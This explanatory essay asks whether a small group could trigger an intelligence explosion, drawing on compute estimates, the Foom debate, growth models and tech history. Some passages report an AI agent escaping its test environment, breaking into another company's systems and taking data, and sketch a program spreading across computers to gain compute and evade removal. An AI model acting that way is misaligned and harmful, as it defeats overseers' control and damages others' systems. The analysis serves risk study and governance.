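# Could a small group or a malicious actor set off an intelligence explosion without a large institution behind it?

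## What the question asks and what an intelligence explosion would need

An intelligence explosion is a period of rapidly accelerating progress in artificial intelligence, caused by AI systems doing the work of improving AI. A better system does that work better, so the next improvement arrives sooner. Writers on the subject usually describe the process starting inside one of the large AI companies, which have the chips, staff, data and money. It might also start with a few researchers who have an unusually good idea, a thief who has somebody else's model, or a program that nobody controls and that spreads from computer to computer. How likely it is to start outside the large companies matters for governance, because rules that cover only those companies would do little about it.

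### Good's argument and what it leaves out

The mathematician I. J. Good sketched the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 1959 IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. Good argued that once people have a good enough machine, they can set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" follows. The version people usually quote is from 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, where Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to explain how to control it.

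Good's argument is about designing better machines, and it leaves out the chips, electricity and money needed to build them. With present methods, building one means running a great deal of hardware for a long time. Good's wording does not rule out a lone inventor, but only because the argument omits the resources a lone inventor lacks.

Good's starting point is also more demanding than it needs to be, since a system that was very good only at AI research might be enough. The process is now called recursive self-improvement. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. The essay adds the condition "given enough compute", which Good did not. Other companies use the term more loosely, and some count any contribution from AI to the making of models,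 according to the Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the newspaper that this weak form has gone on for years, since developers use one generation of models to write code for the next. By that standard, a student with a coding assistant and a training script already has a loop, but it can't lead to an intelligence explosion unless it speeds up.

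### The one loop within reach

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), written for the research non-profit Forethought, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops through which AI could drive further AI progress. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and the adjustments that developers make to a model after training, while the stock of chips stays fixed. In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over the design work of Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and other semiconductor firms, so that each chip does more. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories, from mining the raw materials onward, so that there are more chips. The software loop has the shortest delay, since training a new leading model takes about three months. Getting new chip technology into factories and producing a useful stock of chips takes many months,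 and building a new factory takes years.

A small actor, meaning a person or group without the resources of a major AI company or a state, cannot run either of the hardware loops. Chip research depends on physical experiments and on specialised knowledge that experienced engineers pass on in person, and a finished chip design is of little use without access to a factory. The software loop, by contrast, needs code, data, trained models and time on computers, all of which people can copy, rent or steal. Some of this work also takes few resources. A developer can test certain post-training changes, such as a better prompt or a better set of tools around the model, within a day. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that selected changes of this kind improve a model as much as using 5 to 30 times more computing in training would. Forethought expects the gains from such changes to dwindle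 eventually, after which the pace depends on how quickly somebody can train new models.

A small actor confined to software would also be relying on the least likely of the three kinds of intelligence explosion. Davidson and colleagues consider whether progress would keep accelerating once AI had taken over all the relevant work, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. Their rough odds are 50% for software alone, about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three loops. For software, the answer depends on whether doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency; one estimate they cite is 1.2 doublings, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. A software explosion would also be the most sudden of the three, and they think software efficiency might improve by a factor of about a trillion before reaching physical limits, though they stress how uncertain that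 figure is.

However, they expect power in a software explosion to lie with the owners of existing chips and algorithms, and they expect the fastest explosion to go to whoever starts with the most chips and the best algorithms. A small actor could most plausibly enter the software loop, but they also see the greatest risk there of a single company pulling far ahead of everyone else.

### What computing does, and what an institution adds

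"Enough compute" can mean three things, and a chatbot that answers cooking questions needs all of them. Its developer uses training compute to make the model, running chips for weeks or months over a huge body of text. The developer uses experiment compute to test ideas, for example by training two small models, one on text with duplicate pages and one on text without, to see which learns better. Inference compute runs the finished model. When someone asks how long to roast a chicken, chips work for a few seconds on the answer.

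An AI system that improves AI needs three kinds of compute. Inference compute runs the system, experiment compute tests its ideas, and training compute turns the successful ones into the next model. Plenty of one kind does not make up for having almost none of another, so a group that can afford to run a strong model may still lack the compute to test whether the model's ideas work at scale.

An outsider would find it hard to run as many AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) as a large developer. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times more compute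 than members of the public. That figure is loose and nobody has measured it, but if it were right, an outsider with the same model would be running three agents to Anthropic's 30,000. Davidson told Transformer in *When AI starts writing itself* that perhaps only a few dozen top human researchers drive the biggest innovations today, and that a company with an AI system as good as those researchers could run thousands or millions of copies.

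Institutional backing means chips, staff, data and money. The staff know which experiments are worth running. The data include a company's records of its own research, which outsiders don't have and which help the company automate that research. Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up whose founders include Jeff Clune and Richard Socher, wants to build self-improving AI. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) reports that it raised more than $650 million within a few months. Some of that money may only speed up the work, but the founders evidently thought they needed a great deal of capital to build self-improving AI outside the giant companies, and a start-up with that much capital is hardly a small actor.

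Malice is a separate matter from size. A hostile state may have all the backing it wants, while a well-meaning graduate student has none.

### Four conditions

For a small actor to start an intelligence explosion, it would have to:

1. obtain a capable system, or an idea that yields one;
2. have enough computing to run it;
3. close the loop, so that improvements feed further improvements;
4. keep its lead long enough to matter.

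Even a thief who could steal any AI model in the world would not yet have one capable of setting off an intelligence explosion. Schlak wrote in July 2026 that no AI can create a complete, improved copy of itself, though AI can improve small parts of its own software, such as the code that governs how fast a model trains. Clune put the chance of a self-improving AI at around 10% within two years and 50% within five.

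The amount of compute needed depends on the system. According to Anthropic's essay, once AI builds its own successors, the pace will depend entirely on available compute, or else on how fast the AI discovers efficiencies. A small actor's chances depend on the second possibility. A good enough idea reduces the compute needed, and a large stock of chips can make up for a mediocre idea, so the four conditions are not independent and one cannot simply multiply their probabilities.

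To close the loop, AI must take over the work that people still do in it. Zitong Yang, who wrote a Stanford dissertation on self-improving AI, described two gaps to Schlak. Humans still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. A system that cannot tell a good change from a bad one may stop after a single round. Large companies have skilled people to fill both gaps, but even there, people are a constraint. Anthropic's engineers now produce so much code with Claude that human review has become a bottleneck. A small group has far fewer people, so it seems to need AI that is more autonomous than a large company needs before its loop will run at all. By the time such AI exists, the large companies will probably have it too.

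That makes the lead hard to keep, and the leaders are still advancing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and found that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This does not show that people with few chips could achieve the same speed-up, because Anthropic's ample computing for experiments and inference may have contributed to it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders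 cannot determine how much that computing contributed.

How long a lead must last depends on the speed of the explosion. Davidson and colleagues consider a theoretical ceiling at which effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) doubles every day or so, a thousandfold gain in ten days. A two-week head start would be enormous at that speed but would mean very little at the pace of 2026. If a small group published a discovery and a large developer used it to run the explosion, the group would have caused something momentous, but this would not count as a yes because a large institution would be behind the explosion.

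### Three routes

The most innocent route is a sudden insight: somebody finds a far cheaper way to train or run AI. The human brain gives some reason to take this seriously. Davidson and colleagues suppose that the first AI to match top human experts might take 10^29 FLOP (single arithmetic operations) to train, about 100,000 times the 10^24 or so that a person uses to learn. There may therefore be room for a much better method, but the comparison doesn't show that one person could find it, or find it cheaply. Anthropic observes in its essay that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, with incremental work in between. Still, the company appears to believe that knowledge alone can speed others up. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions partly by arguing that the details would give others "a roadmap" to go faster, as ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating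 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Even if an insight supplied the capability, its discoverer would still need computing power to test and run it, a closed loop, and a lead over rivals who could apply the same idea with far more chips.

Someone could steal or misuse what others have built by copying a leading model, hijacking computing power, or using an employer's machines for their own purposes. A stolen leading model comes as close to meeting the capability condition as any existing model, and stolen computing power helps meet the next condition, but a thief may well get one without the other. An insider could have both until someone notices. In either case, the loop has to run without most of the staff who would normally keep it going, and the owner still has the original model and is probably training its successor.

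A program could also copy itself across many computers, perhaps after a person releases it or after it escapes from a developer. Researchers study this kind of self-replication in controlled tests. It would mainly help the program gain computing power, since each machine it takes over adds to the total. The program must already be capable before it starts spreading, and it must then combine scattered machines into a system that can do research and train models, while surviving defenders' efforts to remove it. More copies provide more labour but don't make the program any smarter, and the labour is useful only if the copies can do research and find out whether their results are any good.

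### The position in late 2026

As of late 2026, a few large companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest models, and they keep some of the best for internal use. Anthropic has published the most detail about how much of its research AI does. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, Mint reported, meaning that it could complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervised. None of the work measured was fully autonomous. Models well short of full autonomy can still do serious damage. In its first weeks of use on a defensive project, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand severe flaws in important software, and in July OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a test environment, broken into another AI company's systems and taken data. In hostile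 hands, such abilities could do great harm even if no AI improved any further. An attacker needs a capable system to succeed once, whereas an intelligence explosion needs repeated improvements, each making the next one easier. Evidence that a small group could cause a catastrophe with AI is therefore not, by itself, evidence that it could set off an intelligence explosion.

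## Arguments that one insight could be enough

Computing power is the hardest thing for a small actor to get, so the case that one insight could be enough starts with reasons to think general intelligence doesn't need much of it. A human brain runs on 10 to 20 watts, about as much as a dim light bulb, and can learn carpentry, law or particle physics. Software that matched the brain's abilities and efficiency might run on a few chips. If it also learned as efficiently as a brain, a few chips might be enough to train it too, and a small group with the right algorithm could build human-level AI without a data centre.

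### How much computing a brain does

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how many operations per second (FLOP/s) a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a brain does. Carlsmith relies most on a method that counts signals between neurons. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals per second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. If reproducing the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the computer would need 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

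The other methods are rougher. One scales up from parts of the brain that artificial systems already imitate, such as the retina, but nobody is sure how much of the retina's work those systems reproduce. Another derives an upper limit from the brain's energy budget and the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit. The last, which Carlsmith discusses only briefly, looks at how much information moves around the brain. Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, with less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. Both figures assume the right software, which may be very hard to create.

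Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues for the low end. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he treats 10^14 FLOP/s as a conservative upper bound, because simulating neurons would be a wasteful way to run the algorithm they carry out. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. Byrnes gives 75% odds that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 card, could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a much higher median, even though their question had a lower bar for success.

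| Estimate | FLOP/s | RTX 4090 cards needed |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end of the signal count | 10^13 | less than 1 |
| Byrnes, upper bound | 10^14 | about 1 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10^15 | 12 |
| Carlsmith, high end of the signal count | 10^17 | 1,200 |
| Metaculus median, as Byrnes reports it | 3 × 10^17 | 3,600 |
| Carlsmith, under 10% chance of needing more | 10^21 | 12 million |

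The range is enormous, but chips that perform 10^15 FLOP/s cost only about $100,000 at the 2020 prices Carlsmith gives. Memory matters too. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores less than about 10 gigabytes of information, then raised the figure to 100 gigabytes after considering people such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. One gaming card holds less than 100 gigabytes, but Byrnes kept the same odds. Jacob Cannell, who commented on a draft, thought that training such an AI would take about 1,000 cards, mainly because of memory.

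### The cost of learning

These figures are for running a mind that already exists, and creating one may take far more computation. According to Carlsmith, an image classifier called ResNet-152 uses about 10^10 operations to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. A small actor would need a much lower ratio of training computation to running computation.

Byrnes thinks a brain-like algorithm would need little compute to train relative to what it needs to run. Raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, probably extrapolating from language models, put the corresponding ratio for AI at several hundred million. An AI running at 10^14 FLOP/s would perform about 3 × 10^21 operations in a year. If the ratio were 20, training it would take 6 × 10^22 operations,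 roughly 1/300 of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. A ratio of 300 million would raise that to about 10^30, more than the 10^29 that Davidson and colleagues supposed. At that higher ratio, a small group might own a machine that could run a human-level AI but have less than a ten-millionth of the compute needed to train one.

Byrnes says he has no great explanation for the gap. People learn in 20 years, so some algorithm has the low ratio. But evolution may have done much of the training in advance by tuning newborns' machinery over millions of earlier lifetimes, in which case programmers would have to reproduce that work. Byrnes mostly rejects this idea and thinks a small team could find by trial and error whatever tuning matters.

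### Spare hardware and a brain in a basement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued at length over whether one project could suddenly outrun everybody else. The institute later published their argument as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for the sudden rise.

Yudkowsky thought that design mattered a great deal. Human brains seemed to have a better architecture than chimpanzee brains, with huge results, and an AI that could improve its own design might go further still. By Yudkowsky's account in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Hanson gave more weight to accumulated knowledge and to specialised components from many companies. Hanson saw the human advantage over chimpanzees as a one-time gain from the ability to pass on knowledge through culture.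 If Hanson is right, a brilliant algorithm would be of little use to someone who lacked the accumulated knowledge and the other components.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the speed of progress as the effort and skill going into improving a system, divided by how hard the system is to improve. Progress can therefore become fast because more effort goes in or because the system turns out to be easy to improve. Bostrom also described a hardware overhang, in which the right software arrives late, after chips have been getting cheaper for decades. There would already be plenty of machines to run the software on, and its owner could quickly run many copies or run them very fast.

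An overhang is of limited help to a small actor because other people own most of the chips. If a gaming PC can run a human-level AI, a large cluster can run something far better. Byrnes replies that a human-level AI run by careless people could cause a catastrophe even if large companies have better systems, because the companies may not use them to protect anyone. That seems right about catastrophes, but a small actor's ability to start an intelligence explosion and stay ahead in it depends on how the actor compares with its rivals.

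Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, makes the fullest recent case that superintelligence will come from a small group, a scenario the post calls a "brain in a box in a basement". Most AI safety researchers now find the idea far-fetched. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training of AI from human feedback, has called Yudkowsky's old expectation of it "improbable and crazy". Byrnes thinks that large language models (LLMs), the basis of today's leading AI, will never reach superintelligence because they lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that the brain has. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units with much the same structure. The design of the whole brain fits into a fairly small genome and didn't change much between chimpanzees and people, yet it was enough for people to invent farming, computers and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens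 of theories about how the cortex works, but none has led to a program of much practical use. Byrnes concludes that an important learning algorithm has yet to be discovered.

Byrnes guesses that one gaming card could train such an AI from scratch, but expects researchers to use about ten H100s, data-centre chips that many people can obtain and governments could hardly track. Training would then take perhaps a couple of weeks. Byrnes assumes the AI would take in 20 years of experience at least a hundred times faster than a brain, by processing faster, learning in parallel, and avoiding the inefficiencies of human learning.

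The most striking guess in the post is that only 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the first version that does anything impressive from superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario, has millions of person-years crossing the same gap. In calendar time, Byrnes allows two years at most and doesn't rule out a single training run that passes both points in the same week. The guess follows partly from the simple core, but there are other reasons:

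- LLMs get useful early by imitating human writing. A brain-like AI would have to work its way up from nothing, so by the time it did anything that LLMs can't, its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems.
- Developers could then improve it in obvious ways, by adding neurons, running it faster, or making copies that share what they learn.
- Byrnes can't see what would hold it back for long at that stage. If developers got stuck on a detail, they could look it up in some 100,000 neuroscience papers.

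On this account, people would do most of the work before AI could do any research, so the jump would not itself be an intelligence explosion. Byrnes thinks self-improvement would only shorten a period that was already short. But the group would end up with a system capable of starting an intelligence explosion, and people outside the group might not have noticed.

Part of Byrnes's argument was his expectation that LLMs would remain research tools, comparable to a search engine or a programming library, and would not become autonomous researchers. Claude already does more than that at Anthropic, where, under supervision, it leads about a quarter of the research. A better algorithm may still exist, but companies with such LLMs are now more likely to find it first.

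### Why weaker versions would probably come first

Byrnes attributes two objections to Christiano. One is that somebody would already have found a far better method if it existed, given how much money is at stake. The other is that developers needn't wait for human-level AI before they make systems larger and faster and run more copies. They could do this earlier to make up for whatever the AI still did badly, which would leave no easy improvements for a sudden jump.

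Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks there is a better objection. In a comment on Byrnes's post, Greenblatt argues that somebody will have a weaker version of the method before anyone has the complete one. Developers may combine that version with LLMs, and it will probably first become useful on a very large computer. Greenblatt expects someone with a big cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

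Greenblatt also doubts that a simple core idea would let developers finish quickly. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, but developers still needed many years to get from that idea to current models. A brain-like AI also wouldn't have to start from nothing, since its developers could train it partly on human text, even though brains don't learn that way. Byrnes suspects that training an AI to imitate human text would hinder understanding.

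Byrnes challenges anyone who expects gradual progress to name the bottleneck that would keep it gradual. Greenblatt names computing efficiency. To match top experts, an early version might need a thousand times as much computing as a human lifetime of learning, and closing that gap would take time. A company with ten thousand chips could use a method a thousand times too wasteful for a group with ten. Byrnes's odds for a gaming PC don't contradict this, because they apply about three years after people widely know how to build such an AI.

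Byrnes's answer for the first version is that far more people experiment on small machines than on giant ones, so a start-up or a university group might find the new method and bring it to human level on whatever hardware it had, without bothering to make it work on a huge cluster. The discovery could well happen that way, but it's harder to believe that the group would keep to its own hardware for the whole rise in capability, since every extra chip would help and it would have a strong reason to rent some.

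Evolution gives some further reason to expect weaker versions. It works in small steps that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm probably contains many parts that help on their own. However, engineers who copy a finished design don't have to add the parts in the order evolution did. A steam engine copied piece by piece might do nothing until the last piece was in place.

Even with a brilliant system, a small group with ten chips would spend a lot of its time waiting for test runs. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that look for improvements by choosing which ideas to test. Luuk defined intelligence as the chance of picking the best available idea instead of a random one, and assumed that a test takes every agent the same time. An agent with a 90% chance could be at most nine times as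 fast as one with a 10% chance. When each test took a hundred times as long, as physical experiments might, even an agent that always picked the best idea needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4. The ninefold limit follows from Luuk's definition and isn't a measurement of real research.

### How each side reads the game of Go

In October 2017, Google's DeepMind unveiled AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program. Earlier versions had learned partly from the games of human experts, but AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and played against itself. It used one neural network to suggest moves and judge positions, while its predecessor had used a separate network for each. After three days it was better than any human. Yudkowsky counted this as evidence against Hanson, because a single lab had pulled ahead with a simpler design and had built a stronger player without using centuries of human Go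 knowledge. Computer Go had also gone from never threatening a professional to far outclassing all of them in about two years, without AI doing any of the research.

Hanson replied that programmers already had many simple tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. Doing most of the work in an economy would still take complicated combinations of many tools, so one more wouldn't let its owners get far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson granted that if a few simple tools were enough, the team that found the last one might get that far ahead. AI Impacts, a project that studies the likely course of AI, interviewed Hanson in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. Hanson said there that evidence of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improve a system, or of important differences in architecture between human brains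 and those of other primates, could change this view.

Language models have since provided some evidence for each of them. A single, fairly simple design trained on broad text can translate, write software and prove theorems, which fits badly with Hanson's view that intelligence needs many specialised components. But the models needed a vast amount of human writing and enormous computing clusters, and this counts against the idea that a small group could succeed without accumulated knowledge.

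AlphaGo Zero is a poor precedent for a small actor. DeepMind had Google's money and its specialised chips, called TPUs, and Yudkowsky suggested that those chips or DeepMind's expertise might explain why nobody else could build the same thing. The four TPUs he mentions were for running the finished player, not for training it. Training took 4.9 million games, according to Carlsmith, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. For AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, DeepMind used about 5,000 TPUs to generate the training games.

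Whether the progress was sudden depends on the starting point. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, finds that programs took more than 30 years to get from the level of a human beginner to superhuman play. The same climb took about 49 years in chess, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The last stretch in Go was fast but somewhat foreseeable. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was off by one year.

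Greenblatt measures AI's progress by the computing it requires instead of the years it takes. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the world's thousandth-best Go player to slightly above the best. From this and other evidence, Greenblatt estimates that ten times as much computing raised skill by 2 to 4 standard deviations of the human range. A skilled player is perhaps 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman one 7.5, so closing that gap would take 30 to 300 times as much computing. Greenblatt expects smaller gains when AI is matching top humans more generally, about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing.

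Byrnes also cites AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to bring to the level of a skilled human and very little more to make strongly superhuman. Byrnes's and Greenblatt's readings of this can both be true, because Byrnes is counting research and Greenblatt is counting computing. The last stage needed few new ideas but a good deal more computing, which a small group would find hard to add. Byrnes has also compared LLMs to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and the undiscovered method to AlphaGo itself. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison suggests LLMs will automate a lot of human work first, and that the new method will then win with vast computing resources rather than the few a small group would have.

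### Sudden jumps in the history of technology

Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely advance in sudden jumps. AI Impacts has tried to find out how rarely by searching 38 trends for such jumps, including the height of the tallest structure and the speed of crossing the Atlantic (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a quantity that has been rising by 2 a year, stands at 600, and reaches 800 five years later. The increase of 200 would have taken 100 years at the previous rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

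Ten events produced jumps of more than a century that clearly broke with the earlier trend, and another 53 produced smaller or less clear ones. About a third of the trends contained at least one of the large, clear jumps, which accounted for 14% of progress on average. Those rates are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities* covers 50 technologies, reports big jumps in 12 of them, and includes a guess that about 4 would meet AI Impacts' standard for large and clear jumps.

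The search also covered AI and found no jump of ten years or more. Grace describes the progress of chess programs as so smooth that a point four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, the image classifier that made neural networks popular in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend, though AI Impacts had just two years of earlier results to compare it with.

Small groups made few of the ten large jumps. Eight of the ten took a state, an army or a great deal of capital: an Egyptian pyramid, the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the intercontinental missile and the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, even though the bomb's jump in explosive power, from about twice that of TNT to about 4,500 times, may look like the result of an idea.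 Grace thinks one person, Cyrus Field, may have brought the telegraph across the Atlantic years earlier than it would otherwise have come by leading five attempts to lay a cable, but he had to keep raising money and forming companies.

High-temperature superconductors are the closest match to what Byrnes has in mind. Physicists had a theory that seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 two researchers at IBM found a ceramic that superconducted at about that temperature, and the next year a related material passed 90 kelvin, 140 years ahead of the trend. A weaker version did come first, as Greenblatt would expect, but only by about a year.

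Progress can also build up where nobody is measuring it. Planes got faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far. When one could, in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the best passenger liners. An obscure learning algorithm might similarly improve unnoticed until it became good enough to use.

Byrnes gives wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, more doubtfully, nuclear chain reactions as examples of simple ideas that people missed for years. Wheeled suitcases and new bats cost little to invent, but nobody had been spending billions a year on looking for them. Byrnes also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that was still unproved when the post came out despite a $1 million prize, and argues that a proof can elude talented people for a very long time and still look elegant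 in hindsight. If LLMs discovered the new method, that would greatly affect a small group's chances of being first, although Byrnes says it wouldn't much affect the argument about what happens afterwards.

### Where the disagreement lies

Even if a brain-like AI would eventually run on a few chips, a small group might not be able to start an intelligence explosion with one. The AI would have to need little computing power for training as well as for running. People are the only example so far of a system that meets both conditions, and nobody knows how much of their training evolution did in advance. The group would also have to find the method before the large companies did, which has become less likely now that those companies have AI doing research.

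The method would also have to remain unimpressive until it was nearly finished, or others would notice it. The superconductors and the first Atlantic flight make this believable, though they are exceptions. The weakest part of the case is that more chips would have to make little difference to the early versions. AlphaGo Zero improved with more computing, and so have language models. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to get better with more neurons and more speed, which should favour whoever has the most chips. A small group would then have to make a lot of progress before anyone with a large cluster learned how its method worked.

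## Growth models of self-improvement on little computing

How fast a small group could improve an AI system on its own depends on how many AI researchers its chips can run, and on how much harder each improvement is to find than the one before. A simple equation from the economics of innovation links the two and gives a rough idea of how good an insight would have to be to make up for a shortage of chips.

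### One loop in one equation

Let S be software efficiency, measured by how many AI researchers of a given quality a fixed set of chips can run. Let R be all the research that has gone into the software so far. Then:

S = J × R^r

The exponent r, the returns to research, is the number of times S doubles when R doubles. J is a gain that requires no research. It starts at 1 and becomes 100 if somebody has an idea that makes the software a hundred times as efficient overnight.

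Once AI does all the research, its monthly output is k × S, where k is the actor's stock of chips divided by a large lab's.

To double S, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. But each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers, so the next one takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. That factor is about 0.79 if r is 1.5, which means progress speeds up, and about 1.35 if r is 0.7, which means it slows down.

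Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use imaginary research papers to show how self-improvement could slow down or speed up on a fixed set of chips in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A single AI writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 50% more papers than the one before, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Efficiency would then mathematically become infinite after eight months, though in reality physical limits would stop the growth at some point.

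Self-improvement can produce large gains even as it slows down. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year.

### One ten-thousandth of the chips

Suppose the actor has exactly the lab's software but only 1/10,000 of its chips, roughly the gap that Peter Wildeford suggested between AI companies and members of the public. The actor can then run one AI researcher for every 10,000 at the lab, so a doubling that takes the lab a month takes the actor 10,000 months, or about 830 years. The actor's loop accelerates if the lab's does, but with r at 1.5, the lab's whole explosion takes just under five months and the actor's takes about 4,000 years.

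A large enough insight could change this. If it made the actor's software 10,000 times as efficient, a J of 10,000 would cancel a k of 1/10,000, and the actor would keep pace with the lab from then on. With only a 100-fold gain, the actor's first doubling would still take more than eight years. Neither result depends on r, but both assume that the lab doesn't learn the insight. If the lab learned the 10,000-fold insight, it would again be 10,000 times faster than the actor. The equation implies that the lab's next doubling would then take about four minutes. This is unrealistic, because training a leading model takes months, but the lab would clearly be ahead.

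Ordinary progress makes up for missing chips much less well. An actor whose software is further along the same curve has more AI researchers, but has also used up the easier ideas. Its speed is proportional to k × S^(1 − 1/r). With r at 1.5, that exponent is one third, so the actor's software would need to be 10^12 times as efficient as the lab's to match the lab's pace. That is about the total improvement Davidson and colleagues thought possible before software reached physical limits, so the actor would have to be near the end of an intelligence explosion to keep up with a lab at the start of one. With r at 3, software a million times as efficient as the lab's would be enough. With r below 1, no lead would be big enough, because software that is further along improves more slowly.

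The equation rests on the strong assumptions that r is constant, AI does all the research, experiments use no computing power, and new models train instantly. The last two overstate how well an actor with few chips would do. On the other hand, the equation also assumes that 10,000 AI researchers are 10,000 times as productive as one. Researchers who work in parallel duplicate effort and wait for each other's results, so a large lab would waste more of its labour than a small group. Finally, the equation assumes that the actor never rents or steals more chips and that k stays at its starting value.

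Davidson and Thomas Houlden relax some of these assumptions in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). In their equation, research needs AI labour and computing for experiments in equal measure, and ten times as much of both speeds progress up only fourfold. Those values make the small actor's position less hopeless in one way and worse in another:

| For an actor with 1/10,000 of the lab's chips | Simple equation | With Davidson and Houlden's median values |
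|---|---|---|
| Time for a doubling that takes the lab a month | 830 years | 21 years |
| Insight needed to match the lab's pace | 10^4 | 10^8 |
| Lead needed on the same curve, with r at 1.5 | 10^12 | 10^24 |

The actor is only about 250 times slower than the lab, because the lab wastes so much labour. But the actor now needs an insight that brings a 100-million-fold gain, because running more AI researchers on its chips doesn't give them any more computing to test ideas on. If the insight also cut the computing needed for experiments by the same factor, a 10,000-fold gain would be enough again. So a new method that took little computing to run but a lot to experiment with would help a small group far less than one that took little for both.

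### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson collect estimates that Epoch AI made in this way, mostly using the number of researchers to stand for effort:

| Kind of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Programs that solve logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
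| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data it needs | 1.6 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Chess | 0.8 |

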